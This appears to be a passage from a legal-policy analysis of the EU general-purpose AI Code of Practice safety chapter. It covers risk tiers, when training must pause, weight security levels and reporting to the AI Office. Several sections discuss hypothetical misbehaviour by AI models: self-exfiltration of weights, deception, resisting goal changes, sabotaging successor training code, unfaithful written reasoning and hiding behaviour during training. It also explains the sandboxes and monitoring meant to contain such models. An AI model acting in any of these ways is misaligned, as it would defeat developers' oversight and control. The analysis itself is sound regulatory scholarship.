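The third draft's most demanding requirement was a "model-specific adequacy assessment", a document for the AI Office on whether the company's Framework was adequate for the model it was developing. It had to cover the company's forecasts, test results so far, planned safeguards and any significant risks that could arise during development. The drafters' examples of such risks included a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems and one that made the company's researchers five times as productive. They wanted to be sure that a company could safely handle a model it intended to market.

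Providers had already complained that a similar requirement in the second draft would create too much paperwork for too little benefit. They wanted assessments to follow material changes rather than fixed intervals. After the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for removing the adequacy assessment. It argued that an assessment due four weeks after notification would usually come before training had finished, and so would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture" of the model. It considered the promise to apply the Framework throughout development and the Model Report at release to be enough.

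The companies were right that an early report would be incomplete. If the company in the example had notified on day 14, its report would have been due on day 42, before the first round of fine-tuning had ended. But the draft asked only for "available" forecasts and results, and for plans "where known". The burden was also modest, because updates were due only if significant risks had arisen during development, something material had changed and at least 12 weeks had passed since the last assessment. After a report on day 42, the earliest possible update would have been on day 126, six days after release. The company would therefore have written one report before release, and the AI Office would have learned about the model's risks 78 days before customers got it.

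The final chapter contains no such assessment. The drafters had expected to streamline these rules in a fourth draft, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu they published only three drafts before the final text, so no fourth set of notes explains the last changes. The outcome is close to what industry requested in its submission. The chairs had also stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

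Some in civil society defended the focus on models. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle with the same engine. This is a good argument for testing the model itself as well as the products built on it, but it doesn't establish how often a developer should test a model during training.

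The companies had less success with the full assessment. The same industry submission called for outside evaluation to be optional, on the grounds that the Act allows internal or external testing, evaluation science is young and qualified evaluators are scarce. It also called for removing the qualifications for testing teams. The final chapter still requires outside evaluation, except when a model is similarly safe to another or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. It keeps the qualifications as "indicative" examples.

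## Deciding whether to continue development

Test results during training matter only if they can change what the company does next. Under Commitment 4 of the safety chapter, signatories decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if its risks meet that standard. Because the commitment covers development, it could oblige a company to stop a training run. But it depends on a formal judgement of the risks, which the chapter clearly requires only before release.

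### Risk tiers and safety margins

Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and be based mainly on what the model can do, though they may also reflect how it tends to behave or how much harm it is likely to cause. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier has to define another above it.

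A risk can reach a tier and still be acceptable. In its Framework, the company outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. It might, for example, accept a tier only with close monitoring. The third draft, published by the European Commission, was stricter. For each of the main risks, a company had to name at least one tier that it considered unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. One example was a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data. The final text by Samwald and colleagues has no such requirement, so a Framework could in principle consist entirely of tiers that the company would accept with the right safeguards.

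Companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept, as CSET points out. They must set their criteria in advance, but a signatory can revise its Framework at any time. Having to explain the change to the AI Office deters convenient revisions but does not prevent them, so CSET is too optimistic when it argues that companies cannot loosen their criteria just before a deployment decision. Outsiders also cannot easily compare one company's tiers with another's. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required companies to define tiers on a common scale where possible, but the drafters dropped this in the third draft because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways.

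When signatories apply their criteria, they must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the testers missed some of its abilities, or safeguards fail or are bypassed. Suppose a tier begins when a model can solve 60 of 100 research tasks. If the company thinks better prompting could add 10 tasks and later improvements another 5, it should treat a model that solves 45 as having reached the tier. The chapter sets no minimum margin. The margin was to be "considerable" in the second draft and preferably numerical where possible in the third, but the final text requires only that it be appropriate for the risk.

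### The four risks before release

Signatories must set tiers for the four risks specified in Appendix 1, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

Two of the four risks, cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, mainly concern models that make attacks much easier or more damaging. A third, harmful manipulation, is the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Keeping the model off the market removes much of the danger from these three risks, because before release they arise mostly if an employee misuses the model or someone steals it.

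Loss of control, by contrast, can happen without an attacker or customers. Samwald and colleagues define it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes they list include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A model could do any of these on the developer's own computers, so withholding it from customers does little to reduce the risk. The risk depends mainly on whether the developer keeps training the model and how it uses the model in-house.

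The appendix also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. The concern, as Pistillo summarises it, is that AI systems that help to train their successors could speed up progress so sharply that people could no longer understand, audit or control the results. Companies also want this ability because it would make their own research faster, so they have a strong commercial reason to continue development as the risk grows.

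### Whether the company must judge the risks during training

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory proceeds only if it has determined, under Measure 4.1, that the risks are acceptable. It makes that determination as part of the full assessment, which it can leave until shortly before release unless it decides, based on its lighter tests, that a full assessment is needed sooner. A signatory could therefore train a model for months without formally deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

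A company could argue that the duty to stop applies only once it has made a determination. The timetable for full assessments is specific, and a general sentence about proceeding should not override it. The determination must also draw on the results of risk identification and analysis, which make up most of the work of a full assessment. If the company always needed a determination before proceeding, it could not begin pre-training without judging a model that did not yet exist. CSET supports this narrower view, since it describes the process as one for major deployment decisions and treats acceptable risk as a condition for release. Under this view, the word "development" would still have some effect, because companies continue to develop models after release, and a later full assessment could stop that work.

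The wording of Measure 4.2 suggests the opposite. The third draft required companies to act when they deemed a risk unacceptable, but the final text requires them to act when the risks are "not determined to be acceptable". Read literally, this does not permit a company to proceed without judging the risks, because risks that nobody has judged have not been determined to be acceptable. The measure also applies when it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the risks will soon not meet this standard, and a company can hardly foresee that unless it compares its results with its criteria during training.

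The glossary's definition of "systemic risk assessment" is another argument for a continuing duty. It covers identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks "continuously" throughout the lifecycle, so on this definition they also promise to keep deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A company could reply that Measure 1.2 lists the ways to assess risks continuously, and includes a formal determination only as part of a full assessment.

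Recital (i) supports the broader reading, because a judgement made only after training cannot reduce risks that arise during training. On the first day, when the model does not yet exist, a company can base its judgement on forecasts and on results from its earlier models. The principle of proportionality also allows lighter scrutiny while the risks are low.

The drafting history offers some support to each side. The European Commission's second draft clearly covered training, because companies had to carry out the whole process, including judging whether risks were acceptable, at set milestones during it. They also had to state in their Frameworks when development would not proceed and how it could resume. The third draft kept the conditions for stopping and required companies to describe the steps for ceasing development. The final chapter contains none of this, which suggests that the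 drafters backed away from it. Yet they also made the central rule firmer. In the third draft, companies used their risk criteria "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed, whereas under the final text they proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The drafters may have thought that this rule made separate conditions for stopping unnecessary. No notes explain the deletions, so they are weak evidence for either side.

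The better reading is that signatories must keep judging the risks throughout training, but can do so briefly when the risks are low. A company must compare what it knows with its criteria, and make a real decision about whether to continue when the results approach a tier that matters, but it need not run a full assessment at every stage. The AI Office would have a weak case against a company that made a reasoned judgement on thin evidence early in a training run, but a much stronger one if the company saw its model's scores climb and put off the judgement until release. The European Commission says the Signatory Taskforce exists to help companies apply the code coherently, so it would be a natural place to settle the point.

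### What "prior to proceeding" requires

If the risks are unacceptable or foreseeably soon will be, the company must take appropriate measures "prior to proceeding" to ensure that they are and will remain acceptable. Measure 4.2 lists three responses:

1. Withhold the model from the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.
2. Add safety or security safeguards.
3. Identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

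The list does not include a pause in training, but it need not be complete, because the words "in particular" introduce it. The general rule explicitly mentions development, and a company that keeps training a model is proceeding with its development in any ordinary sense. Companies can still point out that the drafters listed several ways to limit a model's availability and none to limit its training, even though the third draft had mentioned both pausing and ceasing development.

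"Proceeding" could instead mean moving on to the next stage. Under this reading, the company could finish pre-training and then add the safeguards before beginning fine-tuning. The third draft gives this reading some support because it encouraged companies to proceed "in stages". But a model can become much more capable within one stage. If the company could always wait until the end of a stage to add safeguards, the words about foreseeable risks would have little effect.

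On a more workable reading, the company may continue until the risks would become unacceptable, and must have its measures in place by then. If the measures are not ready, it must hold off on any activity that would make the risks unacceptable, which will not always be training. A model that nobody is running has few ways to cause harm unless someone steals it, so the company might keep training the model while barring staff from using it for research. The phrase "and/or" in Measure 4.2 suggests that the company can decide separately on development, release and use.

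On this reading, the chapter can require a company to halt training, but only as a last resort, if restrictions on use were not enough or the company could not protect the more capable model from theft. This also fits Article 55(1) of the Act, the only provision cited under Commitment 4, which obliges providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and does not mention stopping. Since the code cannot add to the Act, a duty to halt is legally secure only where nothing less would adequately mitigate the risk.

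The company itself decides whether to continue development. It must state in its Framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision, but it does not have to give them a say.

### Safeguards during training

Under Commitment 5, signatories promise to implement safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle" to ensure that the risks are acceptable. This applies even before a full assessment, so a company that takes the narrow view of Commitment 4 must still have appropriate safeguards during training. The chapter gives examples of safeguards, but none are compulsory, and they become useful at different times.

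A company that wants a model to know little about making pathogens must filter out the relevant texts before the model trains on them. If it discovers such texts halfway through pre-training, it can filter only the data still to come. Samwald and colleagues give the example of filtering out data that might teach a model to write out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Such data matters for loss of control because developers often read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing.

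Companies usually change a model's behaviour later, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse dangerous requests. But training on examples of bad behaviour can make future instances harder to spot, which the chapter mentions as a limitation that a company may have to describe in its Model Report. A model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The company should therefore keep some tests separate from training, so that a better score does not simply show that the model has learned the test.

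Other safeguards apply whenever someone runs the model. The company can monitor inputs and outputs, limit access to a few people at first, and guard against the model disabling other safeguards.

Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and companies choose them with their release plans in mind. A company that doesn't plan to release a model could reasonably do less to train it to refuse harmful requests from outsiders, since they won't have access to it. Weak monitoring would be harder to justify if the company's staff were about to give the model difficult work and wide access to their computers.

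### A model halfway through pre-training

The training run from the earlier examples uses 5×10^25 operations and lasts 28.9 days, so it reaches its halfway point on day 14.5. Assume that the company's Framework sets trigger points at a quarter and at half of the run. The company measures research automation with the 100 tasks described above, and its tiers resemble the thresholds that Pistillo found in companies' own safety policies:

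- **Tier 1:** the model helps researchers with individual tasks.
- **Tier 2:** it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which the company takes to begin at 60 solved tasks.
- **Tier 3:** it makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

The company applies a margin of 15 tasks, so it treats the model as tier 2 at a score of 45. Its Framework allows a tier 2 model only if the company logs all the model's actions, checks them for sabotage and has a person approve any change to training code. These safeguards will not be ready until day 35.

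At the quarter mark, testers briefly fine-tune a copy of the model to follow instructions, and it solves 28 tasks. At the halfway point, after twice as much computation, a new copy solves 40. If the next doubling also adds 12 tasks, the model will pass 45 on about day 19 and reach 52 by the end of pre-training. The company can therefore foresee that the risk, though acceptable today, will become unacceptable in five days.

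| Step | If the company must judge the risks throughout training | If it must judge them only in a full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Run the halfway test | Must, as its Framework provides for it | Must, as its Framework provides for it |
| Look more closely at research automation | Must, but chooses how | Must, but chooses how |
| Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Must, before about day 19 | May now, must before release |
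| Add safeguards | Must, before the risk becomes unacceptable | Must, but with no set date |
| Stop training on day 19 | Must, unless another measure keeps the risks acceptable | Need not |
| Ask the AI Office for permission to continue | Need not | Need not |
| Keep a record of the key decisions | Must | Must |

The company's best argument for training past day 19 is that the danger comes from the model doing research, not from its existence. It could let only the testers run the model, in a sealed environment, until the other safeguards were ready on day 35. It would need evidence that the sealed environment worked and that the company's security could protect a tier 2 model from theft. It would also have to reassess the risks with these restrictions in place, which is difficult to do well in under five days, even if the company reuses earlier results.

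If the argument fails, the company has to stop. It can save the model, use the chips for other work and resume later, so the main consequence is delay. A pause from day 19 to day 35 would move the planned release from day 120 to about day 136. If the company also had to spend 20 business days on new tests after the safeguards were ready, it could not resume until about day 63, and the release would slip to about day 164. How much testing must come "prior to proceeding" could therefore matter more to the company than the safeguards.

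Changing the tier would be much cheaper. If the company decided on day 15 that tier 2 should begin at 70 tasks, the same margin would put the warning line at 55, and the expected score of 52 would no longer cross it during pre-training. The chapter does not forbid such a change, but the company would have to explain it in the changelog, and the score it had just seen would not be a good enough reason.

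## Securing model weights before release

The company in the last example could justify training past day 19 only if nobody could steal the more capable model. Signatories address this risk in Commitment 6 of the safety chapter, where they promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The weights most need protection, because anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

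### A duty that does not depend on release

The security commitment is the one most plainly aimed at unreleased models. It applies throughout the model's lifecycle, whether or not the model has been placed on the market. A signatory must keep up the protection until it publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

If the company cancels its model on day 90 and stores the weights, it will never owe the AI Office a Model Report, but it must guard the weights for as long as it keeps them. That duty ends only when it has deleted every copy, including backups and checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training). All this assumes that the model was in scope, which is less certain if the company never meant to sell it.

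A model sold through an online service also stays covered, because customers receive its answers but not its weights. Two parts of Appendix 4, which lists the security measures, concern "unreleased model parameters", where "parameters" means weights. The duty ends only when the weights are published or deleted, so "unreleased" probably means unpublished and includes the weights of a chatbot already in public use.

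### The attackers a company must plan for

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the company expects. Samwald and colleagues define the external threats by three features:

- The attackers are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
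- They spend several months on the operation, with a total budget of up to EUR 1 million.
- They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

This describes a well-organised criminal group, not an intelligence service, and corresponds roughly to the third of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. The table uses the short definitions from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

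| Level | Attacks that the system can probably stop | Place in the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | Below the minimum |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target | Below the minimum |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Roughly the minimum |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Needed only if the company expects such attackers |
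| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | Needed only if the company expects such attackers |

The third draft of the code named SL3 as the minimum. The final version of the chapter describes the attackers in its own words and cites the RAND report only as an example of guidance that a signatory can compare its protections with.

Whether a company must do more than the minimum depends on which attackers it "expects". It must consider the current and expected capabilities of its models, so a company that forecasts a model able to automate AI research would find it hard to argue that no government will try to steal it. But the chapter does not mention governments as attackers, and the company is the first to judge which attackers to expect. The minimum may also become harder to meet, because it is defined by an attacker's people, time and money, and EUR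 1 million will pay for a stronger attack as AI hacking tools improve.

### Protecting the weights during training

Appendix 4 lists at least one specific measure for each security objective. A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. Appendix 4.1 covers ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication, email filters and software updates.

Appendix 4.2 requires the company to keep an internal registry of every device and location that stores copies of the weights, and to set up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage. The company must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory. It must also restrict data centre access to people who need it, and inspect the sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

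These rules are harder to follow during training than for a finished product. If the company in the example saves a checkpoint every six hours, it will have about 115 copies of the weights by the end of pre-training, and the registry must account for all of them. Encrypting stored weights also doesn't protect the weights that the chips are using. For those, the appendix suggests, "as appropriate", confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while processing them.

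Current chips offer only part of this protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, points out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of it, and that makers of commercial chips do not design against physical attacks. A company could therefore reasonably decide not to rely on confidential computing for a large run, but it would have to prevent access to the weights in use some other way.

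Appendix 4.3 limits who and what can reach the weights through software. The company must authorise only the people and programs that need access, and check those permissions at least every six months. In the example, only 120 days pass between the start of training and release, so an engineer who left the project on day 30 could still have access on launch day. The company's security team must also review any software interface to the weights, or automated tools must do so to a high standard.

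Another measure is to limit how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 10^12 bytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or 1.25×10^9 bytes per second, could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the company capped outgoing data at 10^6 bytes per second, the same theft would take 11.6 days, long enough for someone to notice. The chapter does not set a figure for the cap. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on bandwidth, which would still work even if attackers defeated the software.

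Appendix 4.5 covers checks on whether the security measures work. Companies must hire or assign people to attack their systems, pay outsiders who find flaws in public-facing ones, test the integrity of their staff from time to time, and monitor all networks and devices for suspicious activity. The appendix also provides for regular independent reviews, but only where "internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a large security team could argue that it doesn't need them. This rule is weaker than the one for model evaluations, which normally requires outside evaluators even if a company has excellent testers.

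### Models as insider threats

Many of the measures that keep criminals out do not stop insiders, who already have access. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and also include accidental leaks. Their examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and a model that copies its own weights out of the company ("self-exfiltration").

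Appendix 4.4 requires companies to guard against human insiders by running background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, and by training staff to recognise and report threats. Companies must also use sandboxes for models, which are closed environments where a model can run code without reaching the rest of the network, and check training data for signs of tampering.

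A model that a company runs in-house is both an asset to protect and a possible insider threat. The threat need not come from a systemic-risk model, because the glossary's term "AI model" covers all models. A small research model or another company's coding assistant can therefore be an insider threat to the weights of a covered model. A company must protect its covered models from an experimental model even if it believes the experimental model is outside the code.

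The specific measures cover less than the definition. Appendix 4.3 limits the number of *people* with less restricted access to the weights, but 50 engineers might each run 20 copies of a model under their own accounts, making 1,000 copies that could act as insiders. The company can close this gap by applying the rule that only required software may have access. The only listed measure against sabotage is the check of training data, which would not catch a model that quietly altered the code for training its successor. But the listed measures are a minimum. Appendix 4.4 expressly mentions sabotage by models, and a signatory must do whatever is appropriate to meet its Security Goal, which probably includes reviewing any training code its models write.

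Sandboxes also make a model less useful, because an AI researcher that cannot reach the company's computers cannot do much research. Thiergart and colleagues propose a compromise in which the weights would stay in small, tightly controlled enclaves, and AI models would run experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the company's isolated network. Their draft has no measures specific to misaligned models, because they argue that defences against governments largely overlap with those against a model trying to escape. These defences give only limited protection against tampered data, since Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection of hostile content an unsolved research problem.

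### The exemption for models behind open ones

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, probably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The glossary says that these comparisons are between single versions of models. The chapter does not say whether a checkpoint counts as a version, but a checkpoint would be the natural unit to compare during training.

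Take the 100 research tasks from the earlier example, and suppose that the best downloadable model solves 40 of them. If research ability were the only capability that mattered, the run would go through three phases:

1. **Until day 5.8,** the model is below the compute threshold, so the commitment does not normally apply.
2. **From day 5.8 to day 14.5,** it is in scope but exempt, because it solves fewer than 40 tasks.
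3. **From day 14.5,** it matches the open model. It is no longer inferior, so the exemption ends.

The date depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Outsiders may have spent months learning how to get the best results from the open model, while the company's testers have had a few hours with each checkpoint. If better prompting would add 10 tasks to the checkpoint's score, the checkpoint actually matched the open model when its measured score was 30, on about day 8. A company that relied on the measured score would have left a covered model without the required protection for six days.

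A finished model can also become exempt again, once open models overtake it. How soon that happens depends on the gap between open and closed models:

- **Overall ability:** Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
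- **Cyber capabilities:** The gap is wider here. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached the estimate in the title by comparing the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

At the average lag Epoch AI reports, a downloadable model would match the best closed models of day 120 at around day 240. The duty to guard a shelved model until its deletion may therefore last only months in practice. It would last longer if the model was well ahead of everything on the market when the company shelved it.

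The chapter does not explain whether "inferior" refers to overall ability or to each capability separately. The difference matters because, on these figures, a model five months behind the closed frontier in everything is probably worse than the best open model overall but may be better at hacking. Comparing each capability separately fits the exemption's purpose better, because a thief would still gain something by stealing a model that was better at hacking. It is also closer to the chapter's test for "similarly safe" models, which requires the scores on all the relevant benchmarks to be no higher, apart from minor differences.

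Even on that reading, the exemption has two weaknesses. An intruder who breaks in on day 10, when the checkpoint is exempt, can stay in the network and copy the finished weights on day 29. The reasoning about thieves also does not cover sabotage by the model itself, which can damage the company's other work even if it is weaker than a free download. Yet the exemption removes the whole commitment for that model, including the sandbox. The company must still apply the safeguards under Commitment 5 and protect any stronger model from the exempt one. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act has no such exemption, though "adequate" protection for a weak model may require little.

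Under Measure 6.2, a company that loses the exemption may stage its protections "appropriately in line with the increase in model capabilities". For example, it could run early checkpoints under its ordinary controls and tighten access as test scores rise. But the Security Goal must take expected capabilities into account, and pre-training in the example takes only 29 days. Thiergart and colleagues stress that building secure facilities and buying suitable hardware can take years. The company must therefore start work on these slower protections long before training begins, even if it switches on other controls later.

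### Whether the minimum is high enough

Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. That is 100 times the people and roughly 1,000 times the money in the code's minimum. Their main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. They argue that at that stage, a model's economic value comes increasingly from the research it does in-house, more than from sales to customers. The weights most worth stealing could then belong to a model that has only been used inside the company.

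*Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly proposes a stricter default for internally deployed models that pose more risk than the company's leading public model. They should be able to withstand attacks by at least the leading cyber-capable institutions, which corresponds to SL4. The safety chapter, by contrast, sets the same minimum before and after release.

Companies have two main replies, and both appear in the Google DeepMind safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The first is that stricter security can hold back innovation. For models that give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the policy recommends only SL2, because it considers the harm to innovation from higher levels "likely not warranted". The code's minimum is stricter than SL2. The second reply is that security works only if every company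 has it. The policy recommends SL4 for models that can automate machine-learning research, but emphasises that the whole frontier AI field must adopt it. If only one company adopts SL4, a government can steal a similar model from a rival.

The second reply supports a high common standard better than a low one. A code can solve this kind of problem, and the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, but the drafters could still have required SL4 for models that reach a certain level of research ability. They could hardly have required SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues, whose advisers included security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, hope only to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

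SL3 is a reasonable minimum for a signatory some way behind the frontier, but it is too low for a company whose unreleased models do much of its research. The AI Office would have to rely on the words "other expected threat actors" to demand more. The company would specify which threat actors it plans to defend against in its Security Goal, which it has to describe in the Model Report, so the AI Office might not see the goal for an unreleased model.

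Even if the weights were better protected, a thief who learned how a company trained its model might be able to build a similar one. RAND has since extended its five security levels to such "algorithmic insights" and identified 44 ways of attacking them. Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 protect only the weights. General office security and the checks on insiders give training methods some protection, but the chapter has no objective specifically for keeping them secret.

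## What the AI Office is told before and after release

Most of what a signatory discloses about a model, including its Security Goal, reaches the AI Office only when the company releases the model. Before then, the company must send the Office a notice under Article 52, its Framework and reports on any serious incidents. The table lists the documents roughly in the order they fall due, although an incident can happen at any time.

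| Document | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 52 | Within two weeks of the company's knowing that the model will cross the compute threshold | Estimate of training compute |
| Framework and its updates | Within five business days of the company's approval | Trigger points, risk tiers, planned safeguards, forecasts |
| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | What happened, who suffered harm, the company's response |
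| Further incident reports | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident | New findings |
| Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolution | Full account, including the root cause |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim report | Test results, safeguards, reasons for accepting the risks, use of the model, plans |
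| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of approval, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models on the market | The same, with a list of changes |
| Detailed records | On request | Architecture, evaluations, safeguards, key decisions |

The company has five business days to send the Office a Framework once it is "confirmed", which Samwald and colleagues define as having the approvals that the company's own procedures require. If the company in the earlier examples were new to the code and confirmed its first Framework on day 42, the Office would have it by about day 49, ten weeks before the release on day 120. But the company partly controls this timing, because if its board takes a month to sign an update, the Office also receives it a month later.

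The chapter does not require a signatory to wait for the AI Office's reply to any of these documents. A signatory can submit its Model Report and release the model to customers later the same day.

### Forecasts in the Framework

A Framework covers the whole company, so it need not mention any particular model in training. Its information for the AI Office on unreleased work consists mainly of forecasts. For each systemic risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on estimates made jointly with other developers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

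The company must forecast when it will have such a model, not when it will sell one, and the measure does not limit "existing models" to those on the market. Suppose that all the company's products are in tier 1 for research automation, but a model that only its engineers use has reached tier 2. If that model is in scope, the company should now be forecasting tier 3, and the AI Office could infer from the forecast that a tier 2 model already exists.

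Forecasts can also change during a training run. Suppose the company had forecast reaching tier 2 in 9 to 15 months, but the halfway test on day 14.5 suggests that fine-tuning could get the model there within weeks of the end of pre-training. Signatories must keep the information in their Frameworks up to date, so the company should move the forecast date earlier. If it approved the change on day 20, the AI Office would know by day 27, three months before release. The Office might not see the test scores, though the company might cite them to justify the new date. A wrong forecast is not in itself a breach, because the chapter's recitals treat information about future developments as subject to change.

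The company need not send the AI Office its periodic review of the Framework, because Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates. The review would give the Office more information, since in it the company lists any times it failed to follow the Framework and considers how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months.

### What the Model Report reveals about unreleased work

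The Model Report is far more detailed. In it, the company must justify its decision to accept the risks and give all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must also supply any available reports from outside evaluators. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it.

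Several parts of the report concern work customers never see. Under Measure 7.1, the company describes how it has used the model and expects people to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If engineers had used the model since day 75 to write training code for its successor, the AI Office would learn this on day 120. The company must also describe any versions it uses but does not sell, such as one without the usual refusals, and explain how their risks and safeguards differ.

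Measure 7.3 requires an outline of the next six months. The company must describe the techniques and resources, including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop the model further. It must also explain how future versions and "more advanced models" may differ from its current ones in what they can do and how they tend to behave, and which new safeguards it plans for them. This is the closest thing in the chapter to an advance report on a successor model. But the outline need only be "high-level", so a company could probably satisfy the measure with a few paragraphs.

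Under Measure 7.5, the company reports anything about the model's development, release or use that materially changes the wider risks. The examples include:

- a scaling law (a regular relationship between, for instance, computing power and performance) that suggests a new way to improve models;
- a new architecture that makes models much more capable or efficient;
- training methods that make it easier to spread a training run over several sites;
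- written reasoning that people find harder to read.

The first three could be among a company's most valuable trade secrets. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep them confidential, which should make companies more willing to disclose them. But the measure covers only changes that result from the model in the report. If another team makes a breakthrough on a separate model, the company doesn't have to disclose it until it reports on that model, and it may never do so.

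The chapter also allows, but does not require, a company to cover several models in one report if readers could not understand its risk management for one without the others. A product distilled from a larger, unreleased model is an obvious candidate.

If the company needs more time, it can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, provided the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must supply an interim report without delay, but this only has to contain its reasons for proceeding and the information under Measure 7.5. In the example, the test results, the plans for the next six months and the account of in-house use might not arrive until about day 141, three weeks after customers got the model.

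### Updates after release

The grounds for updating a Model Report include changes to the model, an incident involving a similar model, and a big improvement in testing methods. If a company deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before it offers the changed version to customers. If only its own staff will use the changed version, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish.

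For its most capable models on the market, the company must also provide an update at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

1. The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
2. The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

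In the example, the first six-monthly update would be due around day 303. If the company planned to launch a successor on day 325, it could skip the update and report on the successor instead. The chapter sets no new deadline if the launch then slips, but the company could no longer rely on the exception once the launch was a month or more away.

These updates matter for unreleased work because each one must include a new outline of the next six months. Under the first exception, a company might leave its public model unchanged for a year while it builds a much stronger one in-house. It would not have to send six-monthly updates on the public model, so the AI Office's latest account of the company's plans could be a year old.

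The public learns less than the AI Office, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where they are needed to manage the risks. Companies may also remove commercially sensitive information.

### Serious incidents

Reports on incidents do not depend on release, because Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle". Measure 9.3 turns the Act's words "without undue delay" into four deadlines for the first report:

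- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights by an outsider or by the model itself.
- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

These appear to be calendar days, since the chapter specifies business days elsewhere. The company must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. It can leave gaps in the first report as long as it records them.

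The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether this will hold in practice. There is little other guidance. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems expressly excludes the separate duty for systemic-risk models.

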